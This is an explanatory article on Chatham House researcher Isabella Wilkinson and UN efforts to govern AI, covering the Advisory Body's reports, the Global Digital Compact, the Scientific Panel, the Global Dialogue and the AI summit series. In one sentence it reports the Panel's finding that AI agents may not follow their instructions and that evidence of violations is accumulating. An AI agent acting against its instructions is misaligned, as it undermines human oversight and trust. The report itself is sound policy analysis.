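# Isabella Wilkinson on the United Nations and multilateral AI governance

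## Who Isabella Wilkinson is, and how the UN came to act on AI

Isabella Wilkinson, also known as Bella, is a research fellow in the Digital Society Programme at Chatham House, the London institute of international affairs. She works on the geopolitics of AI governance, including what the United Nations can and cannot do about a technology that two states and a handful of companies dominate. According to her Chatham House profile, *Isabella Wilkinson*, she came to the field through cyber policy. She was a research associate in the institute's International Security Programme, where she covered cybersecurity, cybercrime and gender, and she held a visiting fellowship at The Hague Program for International Cybersecurity. Her doctoral research at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government is on the political economy of collective action among companies in global AI governance, or roughly, when rival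 firms benefit from acting together.

Her main long text on the UN is *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026), a Chatham House research paper. She wrote it with Rowan Wilkinson, Alex Krasodomski and Francisco Javier Varela Sandoval. The same four wrote *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (16 February 2026), about states that have some weight in AI but lag far behind the two leaders. On a panel about regulation at an AI summit, she called a universal consensus on AI governance a "no-go" in the current geopolitical climate, according to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution*. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, lists her as a guest author. Its article on the US–UK technology deal of September 2025, *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?*, appears to be her contribution. Chatham House's commentary on the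 UN's newest AI bodies includes *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (September 2025) and *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (August 2026).

### The Advisory Body and its reports

UN agencies took up AI well before the UN's political centre did. The International Telecommunication Union has run yearly AI for Good summits since 2017, and UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, first proposed a dedicated expert group in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation and convened it in October 2023 as the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. It had 38 members, according to United Nations University's *Senior UNU-CPR Data Scientist Appointed Research Lead for New UN Advisory Body*, and they served in a personal capacity. At the launch, Henshall (2023) observed in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will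 Do* that the group would have little power itself but could shape a future UN agency for AI. Its terms of reference included considering the possible functions, form and timing of such an agency.

In December 2023 the Advisory Body published an interim version of *Governing AI for Humanity*, which set out guiding principles and listed functions that would have to be performed internationally, but put off the question of what form the institutions performing them should take. The sixth function was monitoring risks and coordinating emergency responses, and the seventh was holding actors to account against norms. The consultation that followed included 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts, over 250 written submissions, and events such as a workshop at Carlton House Terrace in London in February 2024. The Royal Society's *The United Nations' role in international AI governance* summarises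 that workshop.

In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI based much of its case for action on how many countries were missing from AI initiatives outside the UN. It checked which countries were party to seven of these initiatives, including the AI principles of the OECD, a grouping of mostly rich states, and the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI summit in 2023. Only the seven members of the G7 had joined all of them. Another 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African Group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific Group. The Advisory Body also complained that existing efforts were poorly coordinated and that few commitments led to anything in practice. It concluded that the world had a "global governance deficit" in AI.

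The Advisory Body proposed seven remedies in September 2024. An independent scientific panel would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, with quarterly digests and extra reports when new dangers emerged. States, companies and civil society would meet twice a year for a policy dialogue, where they could discuss the panel's findings and voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and technical standards, because the organisations that write standards had not agreed on the meaning of basic words such as "fairness" and "safety". To spread AI's benefits, the Advisory Body wanted a network of training centres, a global fund to help countries without computing power, data or tools, and a framework for the data on which developers train models. It noted that none of the top 100 high-performance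 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would coordinate this work.

It did not propose an international AI agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. The members wrote that nobody had yet made the case for one and that governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. But they did not rule one out, and they listed what might change their assessment: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems in use that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence".

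The Advisory Body acknowledged that AI moves fast and works opaquely, so a government that waits for the threat to appear may respond too late. The proposed solution was to have the scientific panel monitor the threat. But the panel can only report that a threshold is near. Member states would still have to decide whether to start building an agency, and their reluctance was one of the reasons for not recommending one.

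### Three institutions to copy

Most proposals for an international AI body borrow from an existing one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research and gives governments a shared account of climate change, but has no power over them. The Advisory Body drew on the IPCC for its scientific panel, and compared the panel's link to the policy dialogue with the IPCC's link to the UN's climate conferences.

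The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and, in exchange, helps states with peaceful nuclear power. An AI counterpart would check that states and developers kept to agreed limits. The Advisory Body doubted that this model would carry over to AI, because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, while weaponised AI is likely to be cheap and easy to hide. That contrast applies better to using AI than to developing it, since Rowan Wilkinson and colleagues cite a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that a single training run could one day need $100 billion.

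A "CERN for AI" would pool its members' money, talent and equipment for AI research, as the European laboratory CERN does for particle physics. Elliot Jones examines the idea in *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (2024), a Chatham House collection that Krasodomski edited. The Advisory Body preferred a distributed version, with centres in every region. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* argues that such a project might work better among like-minded, technologically advanced countries than under the UN.

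### The Summit of the Future and the Global Digital Compact

On 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York, UN member states adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation. One of its annexes is the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital technology. Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo note in *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* that the compact emphasizes the sustainable governance of AI.

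The timing matters for any claim about the Advisory Body's influence on the Compact. Its final report came out in the same month as the Compact, so diplomats had been negotiating for months with only the interim report and drafts. They also faced other pressures. The General Assembly had already passed two AI resolutions that year, one led by the US in March and one by China in July, and both gave priority to development. China also worked with the G77, the main bloc of developing countries, in the Compact talks. According to Chatham House, China promoted state-centric governance, strict sovereignty and non-interference.

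In the Compact, states committed to two new AI institutions, the scientific panel and the dialogue. The Advisory Body's other ideas were less successful.

| Advisory Body's recommendation | What states agreed in the Compact |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | To establish one within the UN, with balanced geographical representation |
| Twice-yearly policy dialogue | To start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside existing UN meetings |
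| Standards exchange | No exchange; a call for standards organisations to work together |
| Capacity development network | No network; general pledges on partnerships and training |
| Global fund for AI | No fund; a request that the Secretary-General develop voluntary financing options |
| Framework for AI training data | No framework; a working group on data governance more broadly |
| AI office in the Secretariat | A request for a proposal on an office for digital technology as a whole |

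The proposals that survived intact involve governments reading a report and attending a meeting, while those that were scaled back would have cost money or given a UN body some say over other organisations' standards. The General Assembly then took nearly a year to settle the terms of the two new institutions, in a resolution of 26 August 2025. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) traces both institutions back through the Compact to the Advisory Body. The dialogue became a yearly event and first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Chatham House reported that the fund still faced substantial barriers in September 2025, not least because of US cuts to UN funding.

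### Consensus, or networks

Isabella Wilkinson's view of the Advisory Body and the Compact comes from later texts, above all the March 2026 paper. In it, Rowan Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the UN's consensus process risks negotiating on AI "to the lowest common denominator", and they note that critics had already said this about the Summit of the Future and the Compact. When every government must agree to a text, drafters remove whatever the least willing government will not accept. Rowan Wilkinson and colleagues weigh this risk against the important role such negotiations play in signalling willingness to talk and making further cooperation possible.

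The fate of the seven recommendations fits the criticism reasonably well but does not conclusively prove it. The Advisory Body dropped the boldest idea, an agency with enforcement powers, before states began bargaining at the Summit, because it judged that there was no demand for one. Consensus rules cannot explain that omission, except insofar as the experts wrote with those states in mind.

A thinner text is not always worse, as UN talks on a cybercrime treaty, in the field where Wilkinson began, show. States were supposed to reach consensus there too, although a two-thirds majority could decide if they failed. Russia, China and others wanted a long list of offences, including some concerning online content, while EU members, the US and the UK wanted a short one. Chatham House's *What is the UN cybercrime treaty and why does it matter?* (2023) found that the draft of June 2023 took a relatively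 narrow approach to criminalisation, and warned that a long list would endanger freedom of expression. A shorter list was therefore better for human rights. The complaint about the Compact is different because states mostly dropped help for poorer countries and machinery for coordination.

Cameron Kerry, a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, made the more basic objection that the UN should not be trying to do most of this. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, was responding in August to a leaked July draft of the Advisory Body's final report. Kerry thought the draft would have placed a UN "superstructure" over work that other groups were already doing well. The G7 had produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which 53 countries later endorsed. The OECD had supplied definitions that EU legislators and the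 General Assembly both used. Several governments had founded AI safety institutes. Kerry saw strength in this untidy arrangement because overlapping networks can move quickly, and one can fail without bringing down the rest. Kerry argued that a body of 193 states with very different interests could not match that, so the UN should support these networks and concentrate on widening access to AI, where its broad membership is an advantage. Kerry thought it made sense for a UN AI office to facilitate this work, but not to make policy.

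The final report partly addresses this. The Advisory Body describes the UN as an "enabling connector" and its AI office as "glue", and it accepts that the UN should step aside in some areas. But it kept the standards exchange, with a mandate to evaluate other bodies' standards, which was one of the functions Kerry had singled out.

The UN's claim to be the only place where every state has a seat counts against Kerry's argument. The Advisory Body argues that including every state is both fairer and more effective, because rules that cover only some countries invite a race to the bottom on safety in the others, and an AI incident may originate in several jurisdictions at once. Kerry thought the figure of 118 excluded countries proved little, because it was natural for the G7 to lead where AI was most advanced, and countries such as Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria took part in at least one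 of the existing groups. The count does leave out regional agreements and everything the UN itself had produced. But Kerry's best example of full participation, the recommendation on AI ethics, came from UNESCO, a UN agency.

Which countries need to take part depends on what governance is meant to do. Testing the most powerful models requires the few governments that have the developers and the expertise, and adding 180 more will not speed it up. But it is hard to decide legitimately who gets access to AI, or whose languages and data go into it, without the countries concerned. The two sides are closer on this than Kerry's tone suggests.

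Kerry's confidence in the networks now looks less justified. In August 2024 they showed "a remarkably high level of cooperation", and US agencies were carrying out President Biden's executive order on AI. By March 2026, Rowan Wilkinson and colleagues described a US administration that preferred to shield its AI industry from any regulation, and they concluded that none of the UN, the OECD, the EU or the G20 had made substantial progress on global AI governance.

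## The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The resolution set the terms for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue. Three weeks later, Chatham House called the arrangement a "symbolic triumph" and by far the most inclusive approach to governing AI, but expected the two bodies to be "mostly powerless". The Panel has since published its first report and the Dialogue has met once, which gives some evidence for judging this assessment.

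### How the two bodies work

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General drew up a list of candidates from an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them. According to the United Nations, over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and the list must balance regions and genders. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The members elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

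The Panel's yearly report summarises existing research and must not prescribe policy. The Panel can also issue shorter thematic briefs, and its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke explains how far the Panel differs from its model, the IPCC. Oweke is a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, and previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The IPCC spends six or seven years on each assessment, and governments review its drafts and approve its summaries. In the talks on the AI Panel, developing countries wanted governments to give it some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. States could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution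 and left the Panel to work out its own procedures.

The Global Dialogue lasts up to two days a year, alternates between Geneva and New York, and takes place alongside another UN meeting. The General Assembly gave it an agenda that includes AI safety, gaps in countries' capacity, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and the compatibility of countries' rules. Two co-chairs write a summary of each meeting. States do not negotiate the text, which reduces its political weight, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*.

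Neither body is allowed to deal with military AI. Chatham House asked how this exclusion would work for technology with both civilian and military uses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) left autonomous weapons out of its preliminary report of July 2026, and treated the malicious use of chemical and biological technology as outside its mandate wherever it concerns the military domain. But the same AI system could help a terrorist group or a state weapons programme, so the Panel has to divide a risk according to who might exploit it. This division may become harder to maintain. In November 2026 Guterres told the Security Council that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

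The General Assembly did not name a secretariat for either body. Oweke reports that states were unwilling to give the job to ODET, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and wanted to draw on all the UN agencies that work on AI. They were wary of agencies that compete for mandates and donors. ODET had existed only since January 2025. It nevertheless coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with staff from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. The staff who helped edit and draft the first report answered to the Panel on its content.

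Both bodies could be short-lived. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, which Chatham House expected it to do in 2028.

### Who pays

Chatham House saw the UN's funding troubles as a major obstacle. Besides the US cuts, it was concerned that ODET would apparently depend on voluntary donations, including from technology firms. A secretariat that relies on donations may not last, and if it takes money from AI companies, it may struggle to look independent of them. The UN General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to support the two bodies "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute more, provided they did so publicly.

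The Panel did turn out to depend on donors, though the list of those thanked in its first report includes no technology company. The secretariat thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and acknowledged that the Panel could not have done its job without them.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, describe the Omidyar fund as "rooted in technology-sector wealth". They object that the Panel's report gives no amounts or conditions for any donation and no declarations of members' individual interests. They want pooled funding, a standing committee on conflicts of interest and a firewall between the Panel and ODET, which has its own policy aims. They add that none of this is evidence of capture. Their criticism is harder to dismiss as hostility to the UN because Virginia Dignum sat on the Advisory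 Body that proposed the Panel.

Companies may have more influence through people and data than through donations. Oweke counts four Panel members whose main jobs are at big US technology firms. The Panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues point out that it relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its claims about what AI can do. The Panel has limited means of correcting this because it is only allowed to summarise existing research, and much of the research on the most advanced models comes from the companies that build them.

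### The United States and China

Chatham House also worried that China would gain influence at the UN as the US withdrew from multilateral organisations. China had long presented itself as the champion of developing countries on technology, and it had an AI action plan to rival the American one.

The US let the resolution through in August 2025, but in February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's 40 nominees and voted against them. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The nominees were approved by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the US in voting against, although 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it supported the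 Panel but objected to the Russian nominee's links to state institutions. Newsday reported that US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

The US did not withdraw completely. Two Americans sit on the Panel, the most the rules allow, and China also has two. A White House science adviser attended the Geneva meeting and spoke about adoption and economic growth, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

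After the February vote, China's representative urged the Panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and infrastructure for AI, as a "core issue". The Panel's first report covers the subject at length, but Tucker and colleagues complain that it gives most prominence to advanced AI and catastrophic risk. Experts at a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise welcomed the report's move beyond capacity-building into safety and security. The report shows little sign of whatever influence China has at the UN.

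Stokel-Walker (2026) reported from Geneva in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that a Chinese state-backed academy is leading an ITU effort to build a shared system for testing AI models. Chinese experts also lead a new ITU group on AI in robots and other physical machines. Technical standards like these can shape what buyers and regulators count as safe, and they do not need the General Assembly's agreement.

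China is also building its own institution. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, which Guterres attended, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Some of the experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion thought it was mostly for show, with no Western signatories and few African ones. Its existence still suggests that China does not see the UN as the only place to pursue its aims.

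### Agenda-setting without enforcement

Chatham House thought the new bodies could help set the global agenda on AI but agreed with critics that they had no proper way to enforce it. UN work on cybersecurity and internet governance has the same weakness. The UN does not dispute this and describes neither body as a regulator.

The Geneva meeting of July 2026 was large. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives a total of more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs found "emerging convergence" on four points:

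- AI holds great promise for development but also has wide-ranging implications, and countries need capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

A government could accept all of this without changing any policy, and two officials explained why. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", Stokel-Walker reported. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

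AEI, a conservative US think tank, also criticised the UN in October 2025 for combining two different aims, making AI safe and sharing its benefits. It argued that rules about how a technology is produced are unlikely to distribute it fairly as well. In the consultations before Geneva, governments ranked capacity-building first while most other groups ranked safety first, which partly supports this criticism. But a forum that dealt only with safety would have given many developing countries less reason to attend, and their attendance distinguishes the UN from smaller groups.

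The lack of enforcement was also deliberate. Chatham House described the two bodies as cautious by design, so that they could survive a race between the US and China. This caution helped the resolution pass without a vote, but it did not keep the support of the US, which objected even to a panel that cannot make recommendations.

### Raising the alarm

Chatham House also doubted that such institutions could cope with a sudden AI crisis, for example in nuclear security or biosecurity. It asked whether they could warn of a catastrophe and then broker the cooperation needed to prevent it. The UN is more confident that the Panel can give warning, and calls it an "early-warning system".

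The Panel has at least shown that it can work quickly. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The Panel found that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it.

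The Panel itself faces that dilemma. It depends on existing research, so it may not learn in time about a danger that nobody has studied, or that a company has found and kept secret. The General Assembly gave it no emergency procedure beyond its briefs and twice-yearly updates. Its planned briefs cover subjects such as child safety and the environment.

Chatham House's two examples, nuclear and biological weapons, are especially awkward. The Panel's remit excludes military AI, which rules out most of what it might say about nuclear weapons. When Guterres called the use of AI in nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe", he was addressing the Security Council. On biological weapons, the Panel reported that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous agents, but that the extent of the risk "remain[s] poorly understood". Even if the Panel did warn of a danger, neither it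 nor the Dialogue would have the authority to organise a response.

### What the bodies could still achieve

Chatham House still advised governments to use the new institutions for what they actually offer rather than dismiss them. It hoped for new norms, which can be powerful without being binding. It also thought the co-chairs could develop a common language between the summits and scientific exchanges, and that the Dialogue could give small groups of countries a place to hold their own talks.

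Chatham House urged countries and scientists who take part in several initiatives to build bridges between them, and named the UK as a candidate. The clearest example so far is Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel and also leads the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that grew out of the AI summits. Participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion thought that international forums were converging on a shared set of risks, partly because of that report and the Panel's own. Bengio's role in both makes a common language more likely, but it also means that agreement between the two reports is not fully independent confirmation.

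Chatham House's advice on meetings has had mixed results. It favoured holding the Dialogue within existing summits, to avoid duplication and make it easier for companies and civil society to attend. The Geneva meeting ran back to back with the ITU's AI for Good summit. But Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now complained that while participants in the Dialogue had raised the alarm about humanitarian risks, those at the summit spent the week listening to industry. The ITU also launched a commission of political leaders, UN officials and technology executives that had no members from civil society. Sonia Livingstone, who sits on the Scientific Panel, signed an open letter in protest.

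Chatham House had asked the secretariat to support civil society while addressing concerns about lobbying by large technology firms. It had also warned that meetings in Geneva and New York would mean travel costs and visa problems for some participants. Global Partners Digital rates the Dialogue only "partly open" to civil society. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* is more positive and calls the first meeting "a welcome beginning", though it also identifies gaps.

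### From the Dialogue to a global framework

Oweke is more hopeful than Chatham House about where the process might lead. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, written before the Geneva meeting, Oweke argues that the Dialogue's value lies in its legitimacy. Many developing countries feel that others wrote the international tax and debt rules without them, and that those rules have been painful to correct. They want a say in AI governance before the same thing happens there.

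Oweke also sees a route from discussion to decisions, which national AI summits lack. The co-chairs' summaries from Geneva and New York will feed into talks among governments on shared priorities, and those talks will inform the review of the Global Digital Compact, which Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028. States could then add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue, begin work on an international legal instrument, or shut down both the Panel and the Dialogue.

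The route exists because the General Assembly wrote the talks and the review into the resolution, though every step depends on governments that have so far agreed on very little. The majority that outvoted the US in February 2026 could probably do so again to keep the Panel and the Dialogue going. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and one without the US would not cover most of the leading AI developers.

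On 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Secretary-General Guterres urged states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that governments should use the Dialogue and the Panel to build this cooperation.

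These are much larger tasks than the General Assembly gave either body. The Panel cannot inspect AI systems, and the Dialogue has only one more meeting scheduled, on 3–4 May 2027 in New York. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks to reach "common understandings on priority areas", which is far less than a framework with independent oversight. States would have to agree to negotiate much more than they have planned, and sooner.

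They would also have to do so under a new Secretary-General, because Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. Chatham House noted in August 2026 that a successor could not abolish the Dialogue, which a General Assembly resolution established, but might give it a lower priority.

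## Summits, small coalitions and the UN

Guterres has called for a global framework within a year, which is more than Wilkinson thinks governments will accept. On 20 February 2026, near the end of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, a moderator asked her how realistic it was to expect countries with very different strategic interests to align on AI governance. She replied that global consensus "is a no-go" and would not happen "in this geopolitical environment", according to Digital Watch's transcript, but she thought partial alignment on priority issues was possible. She advised backing smaller gatherings first and later using multilateral forums to scale up what those gatherings produce.

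Her reasons were mostly about trust. The race between the US and China was speeding up, outsiders knew little about what the most advanced models could do, and she thought international institutions had decayed to a degree unprecedented since the Second World War. Those institutions used to broker agreement on difficult issues and then spread it. Wilkinson suggested talking about coalitions instead. She said that coalitions in other fields had formed in unstable times around a mechanism that people trusted, even where they did not share values.

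### Splintering to scale

She calls this "splintering to scale". The same phrase appears in Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a comment that came out two days before she spoke. Her remarks and the comment together describe four steps:

1. A small group of experts, or of countries in one region, settles on a workable mechanism that its members trust.
2. A government champions it. Chatham House suggests Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland, which it regards as consensus-building states.
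3. Industry associations, developers and, ideally, the leading AI labs back it.
4. A large multilateral forum spreads it to other countries.

States did roughly the opposite with the Global Digital Compact. They agreed on a text first and left most of the practical arrangements for later. Wilkinson's order would give diplomats something concrete to examine before they negotiated the wording.

The first step raises the question of who belongs to the small group. Chatham House warned small gatherings against reproducing the power asymmetries that often obstruct AI governance. Countries with experts and money to spare are most likely to design the mechanism, and the rest would see it only at the fourth step, when they could only accept or reject it. For the same reason, developing countries resent the tax and debt rules that Oweke mentions. The comment says small groups should draw on "global,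 diverse inputs", but does not explain who would pay for this or what would happen if a group ignored the advice.

The fourth step is a problem if the multilateral forum decides by consensus. The mechanism would then go before the same governments whose disagreements led Wilkinson to rule out consensus, and any of them could block or weaken it. The step makes more sense if countries use the forum to sign up voluntarily, one at a time. That would be slower and would leave gaps, but no single government could stop it. The Global Dialogue, where states do not negotiate a text, is better suited to recruiting countries this way than to writing rules.

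Wilkinson said she had seen this process begin in New Delhi on four subjects. One was verification, meaning ways to check that a state or company is keeping an agreement. Another was on-chip hardware, meaning features of AI chips that could help with such checks. The other two were strategies for reducing risk and collecting anonymised data on how people use AI.

These candidates depend on the US and China to different degrees. Companies can publish usage data without a treaty, but on-chip features need the cooperation of the firms that design advanced chips. Chatham House noted in August 2026 that chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are mainly in those two countries. A coalition of other states could design an excellent verification method but could not make American or Chinese labs submit to it.

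### Usage data as an example

The most progress has been on usage data, where companies moved first. On 19 February, AI developers at the summit announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to share anonymised insights into how people use AI and to improve evaluations in different languages and contexts, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by the AI policy think tank IAPS. These commitments cover much of the third step. India is the obvious champion for the second step because it hosted the summit, but persuading other governments to ask for the data takes more effort than hosting an announcement.

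The first step looks incomplete, because IAPS describes a promise to share insights but no common method for doing so. Two companies could keep that promise and still publish figures that nobody can compare if they sort conversations into different categories or cover different countries. There is also little sign of the fourth step, as the four points of convergence that the Global Dialogue's co-chairs reported from Geneva in July do not mention usage data.

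The example also does not fit the theory well, because the commitments came out of a huge summit rather than a small one. They may have been easy to agree on there because they require so little. A company can share usage data without changing what it builds or when it releases it.

### Sovereignty as a selling point

Countries that share neither values nor trusted institutions need another reason to join a coalition. Wilkinson thinks the message "has to be sovereignty and strategic autonomy". Countries with few resources might pool computing power or adopt a common approach to governing data, and together they would withstand the AI race better than any of them could alone. To make that work, they would also have to align some of their rules, starting with the easiest, so governance would develop as part of something they already want.

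In the paper she co-wrote that month, Varela Sandoval and colleagues describe "sovereign AI" as a strategy that lets a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. This does not mean self-sufficiency. One approach they recommend is to specialise in one part of the global supply chain.

On the panel she cited SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asian languages that combines open-source components, possibly from foreign providers, with local adaptation. She hoped to see countries do more of this together. She did not present it as a case of splintering to scale, and it is hard to place on the four steps because it is a product and not a rule or test for others to adopt. It is better evidence of what a coalition could offer its members.

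The president of Nasscom, India's software industry association, spoke on the same panel as Wilkinson. He agreed that most countries could not afford to build large models alone and favoured sharing computing power, but he wanted developing countries to put innovation before regulation. A coalition formed to share chips could easily never get to governance. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, had more to gain from common rules. Its head of public policy, also on the panel, said that complying with each country's rules separately would price out smaller companies, and proposed a cross-border network to agree on rules for public procurement. Such a network could give a coalition some leverage, since companies that ignore its standards would lose government customers.

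A further difficulty is that governments use "sovereignty" to mean different things. IAPS found three meanings in New Delhi: India meant building its own AI from the ground up, France meant autonomy from concentrated technological power, and the US meant countries running American chips and models under local control. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, announced programmes to help countries do this. The US is therefore also using the promise of sovereignty to compete for the countries that a coalition of middle powers would want to attract, and it can offer chips and models that such a coalition would struggle to match.

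The message also suits some of Wilkinson's candidates better than others. A government that joins a coalition to protect its sovereignty may be willing to pool computing power but much less willing to let foreigners verify how it uses that computing power.

### The case against relying on summits

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Chatham House granted that each had brought some progress, and agreed with other experts that an imperfect summit was better than none. But it argued that the series now included too many countries, companies and themes for its main track to advance international governance. Safety and security, which had once defined the agenda, competed in New Delhi with promises to spread ever more powerful AI. Any global agreement would also need the US and China, whose labs were intent on keeping their advantage over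 each other.

The comment appeared while the summit was still under way, and the results matched its low expectations. According to FPF's *Taking stock*, the New Delhi Declaration had 92 signatories. IAPS reports that it left out frontier AI (the most advanced models) and consisted largely of aspirational language from past UN resolutions. This suggests that UN language is easily reused in other forums when it commits no one to much. The US explicitly rejected global AI governance, while China continued to champion it but sent a smaller delegation than it had sent to Paris.

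The companies' commitments were also weaker than those they had made in Seoul in 2024. They had agreed there to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

Overcrowding explains only part of this decline. The Seoul commitments came from an earlier, less crowded summit, yet IAPS notes that several signatories have not published the safety frameworks they promised. A smaller meeting may produce a stronger text, but someone still has to make the signatories carry it out. There is also no reason to think the US would have been more willing to accept global governance at a smaller meeting.

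*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that critics faulted the summit for corporate capture and for physically excluding civil society, even though it recorded 600,000 participants. Invitation-only expert meetings would not automatically be more inclusive.

Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) are more positive about the summits. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, they see growing international engagement in the Paris and New Delhi meetings. Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, co-wrote the paper. *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, an opinion piece in Deccan Herald, criticises the series so far but sees an opening at the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. It argues that Swiss neutrality and the self-imposed isolation of the US could allow bolder multilateral agreements. The text of an agreement may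 be bolder without the US, since the remaining countries would have one less objector to satisfy. But the agreement would have little hold over most of the companies that build frontier models.

### A "Dialogue of Dialogues"

Wilkinson brings in the multilateral forum last, once a mechanism has supporters. A proposal from the July 2026 Geneva meeting would involve the UN much earlier. Under this proposal, which Chatham House called a "Dialogue of Dialogues" in its August comment, small coalitions would work on their own priorities and the UN would connect them through a partnerships hub. The UN would help them share knowledge and make their rules compatible, without becoming a regulator.

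Chatham House had two kinds of coalition in mind. In compute coalitions, countries would pool computing resources and expertise to depend less on the US and China. In regulatory coalitions, governments, researchers, civil society and AI labs would agree on practical standards for tasks such as detecting deepfakes or watermarking AI-generated content. Costa Rica suggested a modest target for 2027, "minimum viable interoperability". Countries would start with shared terminology, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, incident reports that others can use, and multilingual evaluation methods.

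Wilkinson wants one trusted mechanism to be widely adopted. The Dialogue of Dialogues would instead let countries keep different rules and would provide what Chatham House calls "translation keys" between them. A developer in a poorer country could then show that it complies with several regimes without paying for certification in each. This approach would require less of governments and could probably start sooner, but compatible paperwork does not make AI safer if the underlying rules are weak.

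Some of Chatham House's examples are not really small coalitions. The EU's AI Act is binding law backed by a large market, and few groups of middle powers could offer either. Brazil's AI plan is a national programme, although it supports 100 research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa. The proposal also resembles the Advisory Body's standards exchange, which states left out of the Compact. States may accept voluntary coordination more readily, but their earlier refusal suggests that even technical cooperation can meet political resistance.

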